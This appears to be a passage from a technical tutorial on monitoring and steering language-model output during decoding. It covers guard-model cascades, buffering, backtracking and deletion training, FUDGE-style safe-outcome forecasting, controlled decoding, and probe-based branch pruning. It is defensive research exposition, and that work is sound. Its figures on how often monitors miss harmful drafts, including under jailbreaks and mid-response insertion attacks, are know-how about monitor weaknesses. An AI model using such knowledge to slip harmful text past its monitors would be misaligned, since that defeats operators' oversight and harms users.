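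Suppose the first monitor flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones, and the verifier confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones. Together they block 85.5% of harmful responses and 0.1% of harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues run the verifier in parallel, so the model keeps writing while the verifier reasons. If users see that text immediately, a mistaken alarm doesn't affect them. But at 50 tokens a second, they would see 100 tokens before a two-second verifier finished, and the phone number is only eight tokens long. An operator who wants to keep short harmful content off the screen has to withhold the text until the verifier finishes.

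### Going back

*CARE* (2025) describes a system that shows users only the tokens a guard model has confirmed as safe and keeps the newest ones in a buffer. After an alarm, the simplest version of the system clears the buffer and samples again from the same point with the same settings, up to a maximum number of tries. *CARE* describes this method as easy to implement but limited in effectiveness.

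Redrafting is less reliable when most continuations are harmful. If 37.5% of continuations from "You can reach her at" disclose a private number, three drafts will all disclose one only about 5% of the time. But if a jailbreak has made 90% of continuations harmful, ten drafts will all be harmful 35% of the time. More drafts don't solve the problem, because each one is another chance for the guard to miss a harmful draft. Of 100 drafts, 90 are harmful, and a guard that catches 90% of those misses nine. Even if it passes all ten harmless drafts, nine of the 19 that pass, or 47%, are harmful.

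Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to flag their own unsafe openings and start over. The model writes a special reset token and then a new answer, and the software discards everything up to that token. Supervised examples taught the format, but Llama-3-8B then reset in only 0.2% of its responses to harmful prompts. Preference training, which rewarded useful resets over unsafe answers and penalised unnecessary resets of safe answers, raised this to 49.9%.

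Llama with resets gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a version trained on the same data without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. On a general test of conversation, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

Llama reset in half of its responses. Many of these resets were probably unnecessary, because the comparison model gave unsafe answers only about 5% of the time. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Slightly lowering the reset token's score removed most of this slowdown and left safety about the same. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

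Starting over is wasteful if a long, correct program contains one offensive comment. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, therefore trained models to output the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. If each character in "555-0134" is one token, the model would output the number eight, and the software would delete eight tokens. The buffer has to hold at least that many, or the user will already have seen the first digits.

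Their reward for a response depends on how the model uses deletion:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe answer without any deletion | 1 |
| Harmful text deleted, good continuation | 1 |
| Harmful text deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Harmless text deleted | −0.5 |
| Harmful text left in place | −1 |

These rewards imply an alarm threshold of about 43% if the model's repairs always succeed. When the chance that a doubtful passage is harmful exceeds that threshold, deleting it gives a higher expected reward than keeping it.

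In an attack that places harmful text in the middle of a response, the success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 81% to 3%. Supervised training alone cut it to 5%, so reinforcement learning added little here. The training examples also had harmful passages inserted into good answers, so this is a fairly easy test.

The way Sel and colleagues built those examples did affect ordinary answers. The trained model won 49.4% of comparisons with the standard one when they started from the model's own good answers, but 28.2% when they built the data in the style of an earlier method, BSAFE.

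### Erasing and steering

The simplest form of steering adds a direction, such as the average difference between the model's activations for refusals and for compliant answers, to the activations at each new token. The position where a probe works best can be the wrong place to make this edit, as it was in the rhyme experiments.

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines steering with deletion. Diffusion language models fill in masked positions over several passes instead of writing strictly from left to right. After the first block of text, a classifier with about 4,000 parameters averages the activations at the filled positions and estimates whether the response is unsafe. If so, the software masks the affected positions again and the model refills them with steering applied. The check runs only once, so it can't detect harm that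 begins in a later block.

In backtracking, Zhang and colleagues leave the discarded unsafe opening in the model's context, where they think it can help the model write a safer answer. The diffusion method removes such text because it may push later text towards harm. Running the same model both ways could settle which assumption is right.

### The rule that joins monitoring to decoding

All of these responses wait for a score to cross a threshold. A forecast can also influence every choice of token, with no alarm at all. Let $S$ be the event that the completed response is safe. By Bayes' rule, the probability of token $w_i$ given the earlier tokens and a safe outcome is

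$$P(w_i \mid w_{<i}, S) = \frac{P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \; P(S \mid w_{\leq i})}{P(S \mid w_{<i})}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A token's new probability is therefore proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance of a safe outcome after it. If the judge labels each response safe or harmful, that chance is 1 minus the future risk.

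Here is the rule applied to the invented probabilities and risks for "You can reach her at".

| Next token | Ordinary probability | Chance of a safe outcome | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.608 |
| "her" | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.120 |
| Start of a phone number | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.224 |

The products add up to 0.625, which is the chance of a safe outcome before the model picks a token. The model can still start writing a phone number, because some of the numbers it might write belong to the switchboard. With exact forecasts at every step, the model would never produce a harmful response, and safe responses would keep their relative probabilities.

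### Learning the chance of a safe outcome

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a separate predictor for the second factor. They take completed texts with yes-or-no labels and use every prefix as a training example, giving it the label of the whole text. The predictor therefore learns to give ambiguous openings intermediate scores. The rule needs these scores, although Cunningham and colleagues wanted to avoid them in an alarm.

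Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry. GPT-2 had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a ten-syllable line that fit the metre, rhymed, and ended a sentence. A separate predictor handled each requirement, and Yang and Klein multiplied the predictors' probabilities. GPT-2 alone never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic checker 45% of the time. In one line that had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable. The control made the text less natural, and an automatic measure of grammaticality fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

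FUDGE scores only the 200 most probable tokens at each step, using a predictor much smaller than the language model. Replacing that predictor with a probe on the model's own activations would take a lot of computation, because the model has to process a candidate token before the probe can score it. Scoring 200 candidates would mean running the model on all 200 to choose one.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, start from a trade-off between a higher expected reward and staying close to the model's ordinary probabilities. They prove that the best choice for each token is

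$$\pi(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \; e^{\lambda V(w_{\leq i})}$$

where $V$ is the expected reward of the completed response and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the control. If the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, $V$ is the chance of a safe outcome. The exponential makes this a different rule from the Bayesian one. An operator can increase $\lambda$ to push harder towards safe text, but a token that is certain to lead to harm always keeps some probability.

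One way to learn $V$ copies FUDGE and uses the final result as the target for every prefix. The other, CD-Q, uses the average of the predictor's own estimates one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the phone example, the 0.375 at "at" is likewise the weighted average of the risks after each possible next token. CD-Q can learn from existing text without sampling new continuations, and its estimates of response length were much less noisy than the first method's.

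Applying either predictor to each token didn't make answers much more helpful and harmless than the comparison methods did. A theorem about the best use of $V$ doesn't help much when the estimate of $V$ is poor. Given two complete answers, both predictors picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from.

### Wrong forecasts and the need for a mask

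In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, a correct forecast of 0.01 for A gives A its correct share of 8.3%. If the predictor instead outputs 0.2, A's weight becomes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 against 0.1 for B, and its share rises to 64%, which is better than the 90% from masking alone but still far too high.

The mask is still necessary, as the next step shows. After A, the forbidden word has an ordinary probability of 0.99. Once the model has written it, the chance of a permitted text is exactly 0, but a trained predictor might output 0.001. The weights are then 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for the forbidden word and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the permitted one, so the forbidden word appears in 9% of the runs that start with A. Since 64% of runs start with A, it appears in nearly 6% of all runs.

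A mask sets the forbidden word's weight to 0 whatever the predictor outputs. Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE can't fully guarantee the desired property, but add that a rule can guarantee success when software can check it on each prefix, as with metre and rhyme. The two methods work well together. The forecast steers the model away from A, and the mask blocks the forbidden word if the model chooses A anyway.

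### Looking ahead for words

When the goal is to include a particular word, the software can look ahead without a trained predictor. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) extends NeuroLogic Decoding, the beam search for required and banned words. For each candidate token, the model writes a short continuation, and the search finds the highest probability the model gives at any step to a required word that hasn't yet appeared. It adds the logarithm of that probability, times a constant, to the candidate's score. If the sentence must include "snow", the search may rank "winter" above the more probable "summer" because "snow" is more likely to follow "winter".

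A system can look ahead by generating a single greedy continuation, several from a beam search, or random samples, all of which require extra runs of the model. On a task where GPT-2 had to use several given concepts in a sentence, greedy lookahead raised the share of concepts used only from 96.7% to 97.1%, but it raised people's overall rating of the sentences from 2.50 to 2.70 out of 3.

### Choosing among longer drafts

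Mudgal and colleagues got better results by scoring blocks of text. The software samples several blocks from the same prefix, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and continues from there. This improved helpfulness and harmlessness substantially, though choosing among complete answers worked even better. Longer blocks gave a better trade-off, up to 32 tokens, the longest they tried. The operator can't release a block until the software has chosen it.

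A probe suits this arrangement because it needs to score only the end of each block. *SingProbe Technical Report* tests the idea with Ling-3.0-flash on the 16 harmless openings described earlier, selected because they led to both safe and unsafe continuations. The model wrote 24 branches of 64 tokens from each opening, or 384 in total. At the end of each branch, the Sing Team recorded SingProbe's score and sampled eight continuations, which another model judged.

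The pruning was simulated: the team generated all the continuations first, then calculated what removing the highest-scoring branches would have left.

| Share of branches removed | Unsafe rate, random removal | Unsafe rate, removal by SingProbe score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 90% | about 0.76 | about 0.22 |

Removing half the branches with SingProbe lowered the rate of unsafe continuations from 0.76 to 0.53, matching a method that knew how often each branch led to harm. If every removed continuation had been unsafe, the rate among the rest would have been (0.76 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.52, so nearly all the removed continuations must have been unsafe. Harmful text may already have begun in many of the removed branches, in which case the result partly reflects ordinary detection rather than forecasting.

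An operator who removed half the branches would still have mostly unsafe continuations, after generating 1,536 tokens to extend one response by 64. The selected starting points were also unusually risky, so the test can't show how pruning would affect ordinary answers.

### Contrasting the model with a worse one

SingProbe-Med, the version for medical answers, changes token probabilities only after an alarm. The Sing Team made a second version of AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters, by training a small set of added weights on examples of medical errors such as wrong doses and drugs that are unsafe for a particular patient. After an alarm, both versions score the next token, and the software combines their logits:

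$$\ell = (1 + \alpha)\,\ell_{\text{model}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{risk}}$$

The method considers only the 50 or 100 tokens that the original model scores highest, so the error-prone version can't introduce strange words. Suppose "500" has a logit of 2 in the original model and 3 in the error-prone one, while "50" has logits of 1.5 and 1. With $\alpha$ = 2, "500" drops to 0 and "50" rises to 2.5. Equivalently, the formula multiplies each token's ordinary probability by $(P_{\text{model}} / P_{\text{risk}})^{\alpha}$. That ratio replaces the probability of a safe outcome, though nobody trained it to predict outcomes.

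The team compared answers to the same prompts with and without the intervention, either until the alarm condition ended or for at most 64 tokens.

| Change in the final answer | Until release | At most 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous answers that became safe | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Erroneous answers that became safe or uncertain | 25.0% | 24.3% |
| Safe answers that became erroneous or uncertain | 1.8% | 2.5% |

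Among answers that triggered the intervention, the figures in the last row rise to 6.8% and 9.3%. Timing may limit the repairs, because only 55% of the first interventions in harmful answers occurred at or before the point where the error could be confirmed.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers contain an error and the rest are safe. At the rates for intervening until release, the system would make about 63 erroneous answers safe and spoil about 175 safe ones. It would probably spoil fewer in ordinary use, where fewer safe answers should trigger an alarm. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the intervention started in 4.69% of cases, and the score rose from 88.8 to 90.1.

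The intervention never started on five general benchmarks, including mathematics and writing, so the scores didn't change. Leaving it on all the time cut the mathematics score from 66.7 to 60.0 and raised the average time per request from 37.3 to 60.9 seconds. The team estimates an average of 39.2 seconds for the version limited to 64 tokens.
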